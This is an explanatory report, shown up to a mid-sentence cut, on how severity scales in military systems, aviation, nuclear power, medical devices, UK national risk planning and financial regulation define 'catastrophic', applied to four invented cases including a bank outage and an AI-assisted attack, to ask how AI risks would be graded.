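# How the severity of risks is compared across technologies, and whether AI risks count as catastrophic

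## What severity, likelihood and risk mean

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with a technology or activity, how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is. Governments and companies do it for aircraft, power grids, banks and, more recently, AI systems. Many of them rank possible harms on a severity scale, where each level has criteria such as a number of deaths or a sum of money. The top level is often called "catastrophic", but its criteria vary widely. On some safety scales, a single death is enough. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, review methods that developers of advanced AI could borrow from other industries. They use "catastrophic risk" loosely for widespread and significant harm, and one of their examples is several million deaths. People who use different criteria can therefore agree on what an AI system might do but disagree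 on whether the risk is catastrophic.

Harms also differ in kind. People lose access to their money for a while when a bank's systems fail, but they may die when an aircraft's do. Regulators have ways of placing both harms on one scale, while philosophers argue about whether such different harms can be ranked. The regulators' methods and the philosophers' debate both rely on a few terms that people often confuse.

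### Harm, hazard and risk

Specialists have never settled on one set of definitions, and Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018) consider such agreement unrealistic. Their *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* lists seven definitions of risk. For most purposes the differences are small. A hazard is a source or condition that could lead to harm, such as a worn brake or a faulty software update. Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. Likelihood is the probability that the harm happens. Risk is the combination of severity and likelihood, as it is also defined in *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards.

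Definitions of harm differ. ISO/IEC defines it as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A bank customer who cannot reach her money for a week and then gets it all back has suffered none of these, at least not directly. The 2021 risk lexicon from OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, uses a wider definition that covers economic loss and can include the failure to deliver a benefit. The glossary in *Understanding Risk*, from the National Academies Press, likewise includes the ability to carry on an economic activity among the things people can lose. The narrow definition excludes a temporary loss of access to money before anyone has compared its severity with that of injury or death. This report therefore defines harm as a setback to someone's life, health, property, rights or access to a service.

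ISO/IEC divides likelihood into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For a worn brake to cause harm, someone has to be in or near the vehicle, the brake has to fail, and the driver has to have no other way of stopping. A safety measure can lower the likelihood by changing any of these without making a crash less severe.

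A likelihood also needs a stated period, because a 5% chance over two years means a higher average yearly chance than 5% over five. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of an official assessment of the most serious risks facing the country, estimates the chance of accidents and natural disasters over five years but the chance of attacks over two. The government explains in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) that it uses a shorter period for attacks because malicious threats can change much more quickly.

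Severity describes a scenario and rarely a whole technology. One way of describing risk that Aven and colleagues list is a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. A power grid has many such triplets, with scenarios ranging from a street without light to a national blackout, and so does AI. The severity grade can depend on which scenario an assessor picks. British officials grade the "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. An assessor who considers the worst outcomes from AI highly unlikely would therefore exclude them before grading.

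### Four cases and a calculation

Four invented cases make the comparison concrete.

- Lockout: two million customers of a bank cannot use their accounts for five days. The bank then restores all their money.
- Crash: a technical failure kills three people.
- Release: an attack that the perpetrators carried out with the help of AI kills 60 people.
- Extinction: an event ends humanity.

Lockout resembles a scenario that British officials plan for. The Cabinet Office's *Technological failure at a systemically important retail bank* describes a fault that disables a major bank's critical technology, followed by a partial outage lasting two days. Customers cannot see their balances, make payments or withdraw cash, and some have trouble for weeks. The official scenario is shorter than Lockout, but it also allows for compromised account data and more fraud.

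Crash and Release show why severity and risk need separate words. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose that the failure in Crash has a 1 in 10 chance of happening in any given year, and the attack in Release a 1 in 200 chance:

- Crash: 0.1 × 3 deaths = 0.3 expected deaths a year
- Release: 0.005 × 60 deaths = 0.3 expected deaths a year

By this measure the risks are equal, although Release kills twenty times as many people each time it happens. A society would also experience them very differently. If each year is independent of the last, Crash has about a 65% chance of happening at least once in a decade. Release has about a 5% chance, so most decades would pass without a death from it, but a decade in which it happened would bring 60 or more.

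An average of 0.3 deaths a year describes neither history well. Aven and colleagues warn that expected consequences can be informative for large populations and for the risk to an individual, "but not otherwise". A regulator who oversees thousands of similar machines will see results close to the average, but a country that faces one possible attack will not.

Expected deaths are a poorer measure for the other two cases, Extinction and Lockout. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, Extinction would match Crash's 0.3 expected deaths at a yearly probability of around one in 27 billion. At one in a million, it would come to 8,000 expected deaths a year, far more than Crash or Release. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure from past cases. Lockout kills nobody directly, so it scores zero when we count deaths. To include it, someone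 has to decide how many days without a bank account are as bad as one death.

### Ordered levels, measured distances and the risk matrix

Most official scales avoid that sum by using levels. The UK Government has five levels of severity, which it calls impact: minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic. This is an ordinal scale, meaning that the levels come in order and nothing more. The government numbers them 1 to 5, but level 4 need not be twice as bad as level 2, and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. On a cardinal scale the distances can be measured. Deaths, pounds and days are cardinal: 60 deaths are 57 more than three, and twenty times as many. (Whether they are also twenty times as *bad* is a moral claim, and counting does not establish it.)

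The number assigned to a level can mislead even when it represents a measurable quantity. In the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which covers the 2023 edition of the register, each step up the likelihood scale multiplies the probability by about five, so a score of 4 represents about twenty-five times the probability of a score of 2. The severity scale in that edition is also logarithmic, so ordinary arithmetic on the scores can give badly wrong results.

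A single level can also cover risks of different severity, especially the top level, because there is no level above it. In 2026 the UK Government raised the failure of water infrastructure to level 5, catastrophic, the same level that extinction would get, after further analysis pointed to much larger effects on essential services.

A single severity level can also mix units. *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, a report in Infosecurity Magazine, gives the criteria for a "moderate" rating as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost reaching hundreds of millions of pounds. Putting these harms at the same level requires some comparison between lives and money, even if it is unstated.

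A risk matrix joins a severity level to a likelihood level. It is a grid with one scale along each side; the assessor finds the cell where the two levels meet and reads off a rating. MIL-STD-882E, the American military's standard for system safety, is a plain example. As the U.S. Air Force (2014) sets out in a briefing on the standard, one severity category plus one probability level makes a code, and each code has a risk level of high, serious, medium or low:

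| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A frequent but negligible harm and an improbable but catastrophic one are in opposite corners of the grid, yet both are rated as medium risks. The grid's designers chose to treat them alike, and no measurement shows that they are equal. Other designers could choose differently, and the standard itself permits a military programme to use another matrix with formal approval.

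Calling a risk catastrophic gives its severity on the grid but not its likelihood. In the British register, a pandemic from an unknown pathogen and a national power outage are both catastrophic, but the UK Government gives the pandemic a 5–25% likelihood and describes the outage as a low-likelihood risk.

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend risk matrices to AI developers because they help developers compare risks and set priorities. They add that the borrowed techniques, including matrices, will not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI. They also mention a variant that replaces likelihood with the vulnerability of the system at stake, which might suit cases where nobody can give a credible probability.

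### What makes one harm worse than another

To judge severity, and so pick a column, the Cabinet Office scores each scenario from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Each score depends on the scope, scale and duration of the harm, and officials then combine the seven scores into one number. Because financial services count as essential services, Lockout would register mainly there and under the economy, while Crash and Release would register first under human welfare.

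Scope, scale and duration leave out some features that matter for the four cases. OPSS points to reversibility, which helps to separate the four severity categories in European guidelines on dangerous products. Those categories run from an injury that first aid can treat up to lasting damage to health or death. Whether anyone can compensate the victims is a further question again. Put together, the features look like this:

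| Feature | Lockout | Crash | Release | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Loss of access to a service | Death | Death | Death of everyone, and no later generations |
| Number of people | 2 million | 3 | 60 | About 8 billion now alive |
| Depth for each person | Slight for most, grave for some | Total | Total | Total |
| Duration | Five days, longer for some | Permanent | Permanent | Permanent |
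| Reversibility | Mostly reversible | None | None | None |
| Compensation | Possible | For relatives only | For relatives only | Nobody left to pay or receive it |

Depth is the easiest feature to lose in a total. Lockout disrupts five days for each of two million people, or 10 million person-days. If the three victims of Crash would each have lived another 40 years, they lost about 44,000 person-days of life. Lockout's total is around 230 times larger, but almost nobody would rank the two that way. The totals count a day without a working bank card the same as a day of being dead. Any total across people needs a weight for depth, and the result depends mostly on that weight.

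The depth of harm also varies among the victims of one event. In the official bank scenario, people struggle to buy necessary goods, travel to work and pay for basic utilities, and the Cabinet Office expects the worst effects among vulnerable customers who have only one account. The average customer in Lockout is inconvenienced for a week, but someone with no cash and no second account may go without food or medicine. Restoring all the money later does not undo that harm.

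This also affects compensation. A bank can repay late fees and add something for distress, and most customers would probably consider the matter closed. Money can support the families of those who die in Crash or Release, but it cannot compensate the dead. This is one reason to suspect that Lockout and Crash differ in more than degree. Extinction would leave no relatives to support and no one to rebuild.

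### What hangs on the word

Grading a harm does not determine what to do about it. ISO/IEC defines a tolerable risk as one that society accepts in a given context, based on its current values, and OPSS notes that people usually tolerate more risk when they see benefits and believe that someone has it under control. Grades still influence where attention and money go, but some technologies never receive one. The UK Government treats the evolving impact of AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that it assesses by a separate method from the five levels. It assigns levels to sudden events that AI may cause or worsen, such as cyber attacks. A release would presumably be listed in the register as an attack, with the role of AI included in the supporting evidence.

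Under some laws and company policies, giving an AI risk the top grade, catastrophic, can require the developer to report it, adopt stricter safeguards or halt development. Which risks qualify depends on where the drafters set the threshold. A threshold of one death would include Crash, Release and Extinction, while a threshold of a million would include only Extinction. Lockout could not qualify under any threshold that counts only direct deaths, however many customers it hit. It could qualify only under a criterion based on financial loss or disruption.

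## How safety regulators grade accidents in different technologies

If a technical failure caused a crash that killed three people, it would get the top grade on the American military's severity scale but, going by deaths alone, the bottom grade on the British government's. The grades differ because the scales have different purposes. Engineers use the military scale to decide whether one weapon or vehicle is safe enough, while British officials use theirs to prepare a country of nearly 70 million people for emergencies. Regulators of aeroplanes, nuclear plants and medical devices have their own scales, with different criteria.

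### Military systems

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) is the full text of MIL-STD-882E, the standard behind the risk matrix in the previous section. It has four severity categories. A hazard belongs in a category if it could have any one of the results in that row:

| Category | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
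| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness without a lost working day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

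An accident can be catastrophic without hurting anyone, because one qualifying result is enough. If a $60 million fighter jet falls into the sea after the pilot has ejected safely, the monetary loss alone puts the accident in the top category. The standard counts repair or replacement, environmental cleanup, the cost of injuries and any known fines as monetary loss. The top category also has no upper limit, so three deaths, 60 deaths and human extinction would all get the same grade.

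A catastrophic grade limits what designers can do. The Department of Defense tells them to look first for a design that removes the hazard or makes it less dangerous. For hazards in the top two severity categories, they should avoid relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. A catastrophic hazard remains a medium risk on the matrix even at the "improbable" level, generally a chance of less than one in a million. Only eliminating the hazard takes it off the matrix, and training and warnings don't count as elimination. For high and serious risks, a representative of the system's users must also formally agree before anyone in authority accepts the risk.

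A threshold of one death suits these decisions. Someone assessing an ejection seat, for example, needs to know whether a flaw could kill the pilot, and a scale whose top grade started at a hundred deaths would not help with that.

In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk about the revised standard, Gill (2012) explains that the revision raised the dollar thresholds to reflect the size of current military programmes. The threshold for deaths stayed at one. Gill also describes an additional assessment for software, which combines the severity of a possible accident with how much control the software has over the hardware.

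### Civil aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, starts its top class at two deaths. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance for makers of large passenger and cargo aeroplanes. It grades "failure conditions", meaning the effects that one or more faults have on an aeroplane and the people in it. Each class except the lowest comes with a limit on how often the condition may occur:

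| Class | Effect on passengers | Highest permitted probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | 1 in 1 billion |

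The FAA classes a failure as catastrophic if it would cause multiple deaths, and in a safety assessment two deaths count as multiple. A failure that would kill only one passenger is classed as hazardous. One that would kill or incapacitate a pilot is catastrophic, presumably because everyone else on board depends on the pilots. Any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is also catastrophic, unless other guidance provides otherwise.

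Each step up in severity from minor cuts the permitted frequency by a factor of about 100. A failure that would kill two passengers has to be about 100 times rarer than one that would kill a single passenger, and the same limit applies to a failure that would kill 300.

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation, which Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training company, sets out. Aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of serious accidents, and it seemed reasonable to demand that a new design have no more than one such accident in ten million flight hours. Nobody could check a design against that target without analysing all its systems together. The method's designers therefore assumed, arbitrarily, that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the allowance:

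- 1 in 10 million flight hours ÷ 100 conditions = 1 in 1 billion flight hours for each condition

If an aeroplane had 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, their combined risk would be three times the original target. The one-in-a-billion limit is a practical way to divide up a safety target and was not derived from how bad a crash is.

For certification, the manufacturer has to meet the numerical limit and show that no single failure would produce a catastrophic condition. The FAA generally expects engineering judgment alongside the calculation, because it considers the analysis too uncertain to be sufficient on its own.

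The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades failures in much the same way, and Bentley (2024) summarizes its classes and probability terms. EASA adopted a working group's recommendations on these requirements in 2003, according to a passage from the American rule in a database at NIST, the US standards agency. The FAA revised its own requirements two decades later, with *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

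The definition of "catastrophic", the top class for aircraft failures, has changed. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 20* contains an older definition, from guidance on maintenance, that covered failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The current definition is based on the number of deaths. The two agree for most failures, since an airliner that cannot land safely will usually kill more than one person. But a fault that electrocutes two passengers on an aeroplane that then lands normally is catastrophic only under the current definition.

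The military and aviation scales do not apply to deliberate attacks such as Release, which kills 60 people. The Department of Defense defines a mishap as unintentional. Aircraft makers have to consider outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, but the definitions that Sofema Aviation Services (2023) reproduces exclude sabotage. If we compare only the death toll with each scale's threshold, 60 deaths would be catastrophic on both.

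### Nuclear plants

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) serves a different purpose. Officials use it after an event to explain to the public and to other governments how serious the event was. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear matters, runs the scale and designed it so that each level represents an event about ten times as severe as the level below. The criteria cover harm to people, releases of radioactive material and the condition of the plant's safety systems. In outline:

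| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 7. Major accident | Major release with widespread effects on health and the environment |
| 6. Serious accident | Significant release that is likely to require planned protective measures |
| 5. Accident with wider consequences | Limited release that is likely to require some of those measures, several deaths from radiation, or severe damage to a reactor core |
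| 4. Accident with local consequences | Minor release that is unlikely to require more than local food controls, at least one death from radiation, or damage to reactor fuel |
| 3. Serious incident | Worker's dose above ten times the annual limit, non-lethal effects such as burns, or a near accident with no safety provisions left |
| 2. Incident | Worker's dose above the annual limit, a dose above 10 millisieverts to a member of the public, or significant failures in safety provisions |
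| 1. Anomaly | Dose above the annual limit to a member of the public, or minor problems with safety components |

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale does not use the word "catastrophic" for any of its levels, and it gives deaths less weight than the other scales do. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths but is rated level 5 because the reactor core suffered severe damage. The 1999 accident at Tokaimura in Japan killed two workers and is rated level 4. Only the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated level 7, which requires a very large release of radioactive material.

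If radiation killed the three people in Crash, the accident would be level 4 on INES, or level 5 if three deaths count as "several". Release would again be outside the scale, because the IAEA does not apply INES to malicious acts.

### Medical devices

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, leaves much of the grading to the manufacturer. It has no compulsory severity levels. Each manufacturer chooses its own levels and decides which risks it will accept, under a policy that has to take account of regulations and the state of the art. A companion report, ISO/TR 24971, offers an example with five levels:

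- Negligible: inconvenience or temporary discomfort
- Minor: temporary injury that needs no medical or surgical intervention
- Serious: injury that needs such intervention
- Critical: permanent impairment or irreversible injury
- Catastrophic, or fatal: death

A pacemaker or an infusion pump usually harms one patient at a time. If the top severity level for medical devices started at two deaths, as it does in aviation, the worst harm most devices can cause would not reach it.

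The top grade does not ban a device. If the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce an unacceptable risk any further, it can consider whether the medical benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Surgeons implant some devices that will kill a few patients, because more would die without them. The FAA's guidance has no such exception for an aeroplane that greatly benefits its passengers. When nobody can estimate the probability of a harm, the standard allows the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and evaluate the risk from those.

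On the example scale, Crash would be catastrophic if a device caused the deaths. Release would also be catastrophic if the attackers carried out their attack through a device, because ISO 14971 covers the security of a device's data and systems.

### A whole country

The UK Government's National Risk Register compares very different emergencies that could disrupt the country. The 2026 edition has 95 entries, made up of 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. Officials assess them all against the same impact criteria. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they designed those criteria to broadly match the assumptions that emergency planners use.

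The register's seven dimensions of impact include many harms that the engineering scales leave out. Under human welfare, the Cabinet Office counts deaths directly attributable to the event, as well as injuries, illness, effects on mental health, and the need for evacuation or shelter. Behavioural impact includes public outrage. Economic damage includes lost working hours, and international impact includes violations of international law and damage to the country's "soft power", its ability to influence others without force. The scoring focuses on effects within the UK, even when the event happens abroad.

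For some of these harms the government publishes example figures. The 2023 edition of the register has these bands for deaths and economic cost:

| Level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2. Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3. Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4. Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

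Infosecurity Magazine reports an upper limit of 200 deaths for a "moderate" rating in 2026. That limit fits these bands, which suggests that the government has kept them.

By deaths alone, Crash is minor and Release is moderate. Release could well get a higher overall grade, because officials combine the scores from all seven dimensions, and an attack also causes fear and puts demands on the police and security services. The register is the only one of these scales routinely used to grade both attacks and accidents.

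Two of the UK Government's catastrophic entries reach the top level in different ways. For a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, the government assumes that up to half the population, around 34 million people, develops symptoms. If even one in 10,000 of them died, the toll would be more than three times the threshold of 1,000. The official description of a national power outage focuses on services. Everyone without a backup generator would lose electricity without warning, and the failure would spread rapidly to water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications. People would probably die as a result, but the government does not base its description on a number of deaths.

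### Why the grades diverge

Crash and Release come out like this:

| Scale | What people use it to grade | Deaths needed for the top level | Crash (3 deaths) | Release (60 deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Hazards of one military system | 1 | Catastrophic | Outside the scale as an attack; catastrophic by deaths |
| FAA and EASA | Failures in one type of aeroplane | 2 | Catastrophic | Outside the scale as an attack; catastrophic by deaths |
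| INES | One nuclear or radiation event | None set; depends on the release | Level 4 or 5, if radiation caused the deaths | Outside the scale as an attack |
| ISO/TR 24971 example | Harm from one medical device | 1 | Catastrophic, if a device caused the deaths | Catastrophic, if the attack worked through a device |
| UK register | Emergencies that affect one country | More than 1,000, or enough harm of other kinds | Minor by deaths | Moderate by deaths |

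The scales differ mostly because the things they are used to protect differ in size. A severity scale is only useful if it separates the cases its users have to choose between. If the FAA used the British threshold of more than 1,000 deaths, hardly any failure of a single aeroplane could be catastrophic, because no airliner in service carries that many people. The strictest design rules would almost never apply. If the British government used the military threshold of one death, a large part of its register would move to level 5, and officials would need a new scale to distinguish a pandemic from a bus crash.

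The right threshold for a top grade also depends on the response it triggers. An aircraft designer who finds a catastrophic failure condition can often add a second hydraulic line or change the layout before the aeroplane is built. Such precautions are specific, fairly cheap and a normal part of the job, so it makes sense to require them for the sake of two lives. The British government responds to its gravest risks with measures such as national stockpiles and expert response teams. It needs a higher threshold because these measures use scarce national resources and can't be taken for every event that might kill two people.

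A grade on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) does not have to trigger precautions. Its users mostly need to tell the public whether to worry and other governments whether radioactive material may cross their borders. A large release matters more for both purposes than deaths inside the plant, which is presumably why the size of the release is the main criterion for the top two levels.

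### Whether "catastrophic" has a common meaning

Depending on the scale, "catastrophic" can refer to one death, two deaths, more than a thousand deaths, the loss of an empty aircraft or a national blackout. The word therefore seems to have no fixed meaning, though a defender of the scales could argue that each is consistent for the decision it informs and that nobody should expect more.

The American military's use of two different thresholds is good evidence for this defence. When engineers assess a design under MIL-STD-882E, a loss of $10 million is catastrophic. The military has a separate scale for accidents that have already happened, which the US Air Force reproduces. Its top grade, Class A, starts at $2.5 million of property damage, and also covers a death, a permanent total disability or the destruction of most kinds of military aircraft. The two sums don't contradict each other,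 because the scales have different purposes. The first helps to decide which design risks someone may accept, and the second helps to decide which accidents to investigate, which can reasonably include accidents that would not have been grave enough to stop a design. Gill notes that the offices that manage military programmes have to support investigations into system-related accidents in the top two classes.

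People who follow the same grading procedure can still grade the same accident differently. The Department of Defense lets programmes use their own severity definitions if they derive them from the standard ones and get formal approval. Two makers of infusion pumps can both follow ISO 14971 and give the same failure different grades. In aviation, the definition of "hazardous" refers to fatal injuries to "a relatively small number of persons", but the FAA's note on "multiple" deaths leaves room for only one.

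Even if a severity scale is consistent, its top grade is not comparable with the top grade of another scale. A weapons engineer who reports a catastrophic hazard and a British official who reports a catastrophic risk can both be correct, even though the deaths involved could differ by a factor of a thousand. The shared word "catastrophic" means only that each outcome received the highest grade on its own scale.

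The choice of severity scale matters most for technologies that do not yet have a settled one. An AI developer that adopted MIL-STD-882E unchanged would rate any accident that caused one death or $10 million in losses as catastrophic. A software fault that destroyed $10 million of equipment would then be in the same category as human extinction.

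## How regulators grade the temporary loss of access to money

Financial regulators regularly deal with events like Lockout, the five-day bank outage, and grade them by how long the service is down, how many customers lose it and how easily those customers recover. Scales made for weapons or aeroplanes fit Lockout badly, because it kills nobody directly and destroys no equipment.

### Impact tolerances in Britain

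In July 2018, British regulators told banks to assume that their systems would fail. They suggested that each bank set a maximum acceptable outage time for a service and test it against "severe but plausible scenarios" (The Register, *Banks told*, 2018). The approach became binding in March 2022. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, banks, insurers and larger payment firms must now identify their "important business services", those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to any client. Cash withdrawals are an obvious example for a high-street bank.

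The firm then sets an impact tolerance for each service. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. The FCA (2021) defines an impact tolerance as the longest disruption a firm can allow before any more could cause intolerable harm to one or more clients or put the financial system at risk. The firm must express the tolerance as a length of time, and can add other measures.

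The FCA's *Building operational resilience*, the policy statement that accompanied the final rules, places the tolerance at the first point where harm becomes intolerable. It treats intolerable harm as much worse than inconvenience, as harm that customers cannot easily recover from. For example, a bank might be unable to put someone back in the correct financial position, or the outage might have serious non-financial effects that nobody can remedy. The test is therefore mostly whether the harm can be reversed. A customer in Lockout who pays for everything from a second account has suffered an inconvenience, while one who goes without medicine for three days may have suffered intolerable harm, even if her balance is correct afterwards.

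Guidance in the FCA handbook lists factors for firms to consider, including loss of access, damage to consumer confidence, harm to data and possible spread to other firms. The regulator sets no standard number of hours for how long an outage may last. Firms also have to allow for peaks in demand. For example, losing access to a bank account for five days is worse at the end of the month, when wages arrive and rent is due, than in the middle.

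A firm must be able to stay within its tolerance during a severe but plausible disruption. The FCA's *SYSC 15A.2 Operational resilience requirements* includes an exception under which a firm should generally not rush to restore service within its tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm. A bank that reopened on time with the wrong balances could hurt its customers more than one that stayed closed for another day.

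Lockout has no official grade under these rules because each bank chooses its own tolerance, but it would almost certainly exceed that tolerance. In the Cabinet Office scenario of a two-day partial outage at a major retail bank, officials already assume that the bank has exceeded its tolerance. The British rules have no level above that, so an outage that lasted ten days, or one in which somebody died, would also be classed as beyond tolerance.

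### The European Union's thresholds

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms in the European Union since January 2025, works more like a checklist. Firms must report "major" incidents in their information technology, and a 2024 regulation under the Act sets out when an incident is major. The incident must first have affected a critical service. It must then normally meet at least two of these six criteria:

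| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | Over 100,000 clients, or over 10% of those who use the service; over 30% of the financial counterparties involved; over 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions; or any client or counterparty that the firm has identified as relevant |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a loss of clients that materially affects the business |
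| Duration | Over 24 hours in total, or over two hours of downtime for a service that supports a critical or important function |
| Countries | Effects in at least two member states |
| Data | Damage to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data that harms the firm's business objectives or its compliance with regulation |
| Cost | Over €100,000 in costs and losses |

If an intruder gets into the systems behind a critical service and could cause a loss of data, the incident is major even if it meets no other criterion.

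If Lockout happened at a bank in the European Union, it would count as a major incident after a little over two hours, because the downtime would have passed the limit and far more than 100,000 clients would be affected. By the fifth day it would also have met the criteria for cost and reputation, and probably the data criterion. It would meet the geographical criterion only if it had effects in a second member state.

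None of this would change the grade, because an incident is either major or not. A three-hour outage that hit 100,001 customers would count as major too. The cost threshold is also low by the standards of other industries. A loss of €100,000 would be only "marginal" on the American military's scale. European regulators can set the bar low because the main consequence of crossing it is a duty to report. They want to hear about a problem while other banks can still protect themselves, so the firm has to send a first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

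None of the six criteria counts injuries or deaths, so a firm could report an outage that led to a death on the same grounds as one that only annoyed people.

### An American standard that includes both money and death

FIPS 199, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2004, does put financial loss and loss of life in one table. American federal agencies use it to decide how much protection an information system needs. They consider three ways in which security can fail: someone sees information they shouldn't (confidentiality), someone alters or destroys it (integrity), or people cannot get access to it when they need it (availability). For each one, the agency chooses a level according to the worst effects it could reasonably expect:

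| Level | The organisation's work | Money | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: limited effect | Carries on, but noticeably less effectively | Minor loss | Minor harm |
| Moderate: serious effect | Carries on, but significantly less effectively | Significant loss | Significant harm, without death or life-threatening injury |
| High: severe or catastrophic effect | Cannot perform one or more primary functions | Major loss | Severe or catastrophic harm, including death or life-threatening injury |

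Any one of the effects in a row is enough. FIPS 199 does not apply to private banks, but if a bank used it, Lockout would be high for availability, because a bank whose customers cannot pay or withdraw has lost a primary function. On its own, the harm to people would usually be moderate. The level for integrity would be lower than for availability, because the bank restores every balance. The overall grade would still be high, because agencies use the highest of the three levels when they choose protections for a system.

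Crash, Release and Extinction would also be rated high if the failure of an information system could cause them. The standard puts a five-day bank outage at the same level as a death, under a heading that includes the word "catastrophic". Agencies use the level to choose from a few sets of security controls, and a system that pays millions of pensions and one that controls hospital equipment both need strong protection. NIST was not claiming that the outage and the death are equally bad. The standard gives no dollar figure for a "major" loss, so two agencies could disagree about a purely financial case.

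The three regimes treat Lockout like this:

| Regime | Grade for Lockout | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| UK impact tolerances | Almost certainly beyond tolerance | The bank's own limit, based on intolerable harm |
| DORA | Major incident | Clients, duration and cost |
| FIPS 199, by analogy | High | Loss of a primary function |

All three give it their top grade, or the nearest thing they have to one, although it kills nobody directly.

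### The TSB failure of 2018

Lockout closely resembles what happened at TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers. Over a weekend in April 2018, TSB moved its customers' records from a system that belonged to its former owner, Lloyds, to a new one built for its Spanish parent, Sabadell. The data arrived safely, but the new platform began to fail at once, disrupting branches, telephone banking, the website and the app.

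Nearly two million people lost access to TSB's online banking, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. The Register reported that some customers could not get into their accounts for a week. Others had trouble for much longer, and TSB did not return to normal business until December. Some customers could see the details of other people's accounts, and fraudsters exploited the confusion. TSB received 225,492 complaints in just under a year, and its chief executive resigned.

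TSB paid £32.7 million in redress to customers who had suffered some detriment, which would be about £16 each if spread evenly over two million people. In December 2022, the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million for poor management of the migration and of the risks from its supplier. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, fined it £18.9 million for the same failings, bringing the total to £48.65 million. Impact tolerances did not exist in 2018, so the regulators relied on older, more general duties.

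The regulators took the harm seriously but did not compare it to an accident. Mark Steward, then the FCA's head of enforcement, called the failings widespread and serious and emphasised their effect on customers' daily lives, including those of vulnerable customers. The following year, a parliamentary committee examining bank failures described customers left "cashless and cut off" and called the number of such failures unacceptable. However, the fines were for the bank's conduct, so their size does not measure the severity of the harm. A bank that had prepared well but was unlucky could have caused the same outage and paid much less.

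### When a locked account threatens life

A temporary loss of access to money can lead to physical harm in a few ways. The evidence is strongest for hardship among individual customers, and it weakens as the outage gets larger.

The customers most at risk are those with no cash and no second account, who may be unable to buy food or medicine or top up a prepayment electricity meter. In an earlier failure at Royal Bank of Scotland in 2012, retail customers could not access their accounts or see accurate balances, and some could not pay their creditors, according to BTW Media's account of the FCA's findings. Customers abroad also had problems, and they are probably among the worst placed because they have fewer people to borrow from. The regulators did not attribute any deaths to the RBS or TSB failures in their findings, but small numbers of indirect deaths would be difficult to detect because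 nobody compiles the medical records of people who lose access to their money.

Payments could fail across a whole country if there were a failure in its financial market infrastructures, the shared networks that process transactions between banks. People could then no longer get around the problem by using another bank. The Cabinet Office warns in *Technological failure at a UK critical financial market infrastructure* that many of these networks have no substitute and that a sustained outage could threaten the UK's financial stability. People might be unable to pay by card at shops, pharmacies and fuel stations that still had stock.

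The Irish bank strike of 1970 is a reason not to assume the worst. Banks closed for more than six months, and the economy carried on. *Money in an Economy Without Banks* (1978), by the economist Antoin Murphy, describes how people kept writing cheques to one another, and how shopkeepers and publicans, who knew their customers well, accepted them without being able to cash them. So people can improvise credit for months. It's less clear that they could do it now, in cities where shops rarely know their customers and many people carry no cash. The Irish also had weeks of warning before the strike, which the victims of a software failure would not have.

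An outage could also damage people's trust in the banks. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the financial system, describes three routes by which an operational failure can spread:

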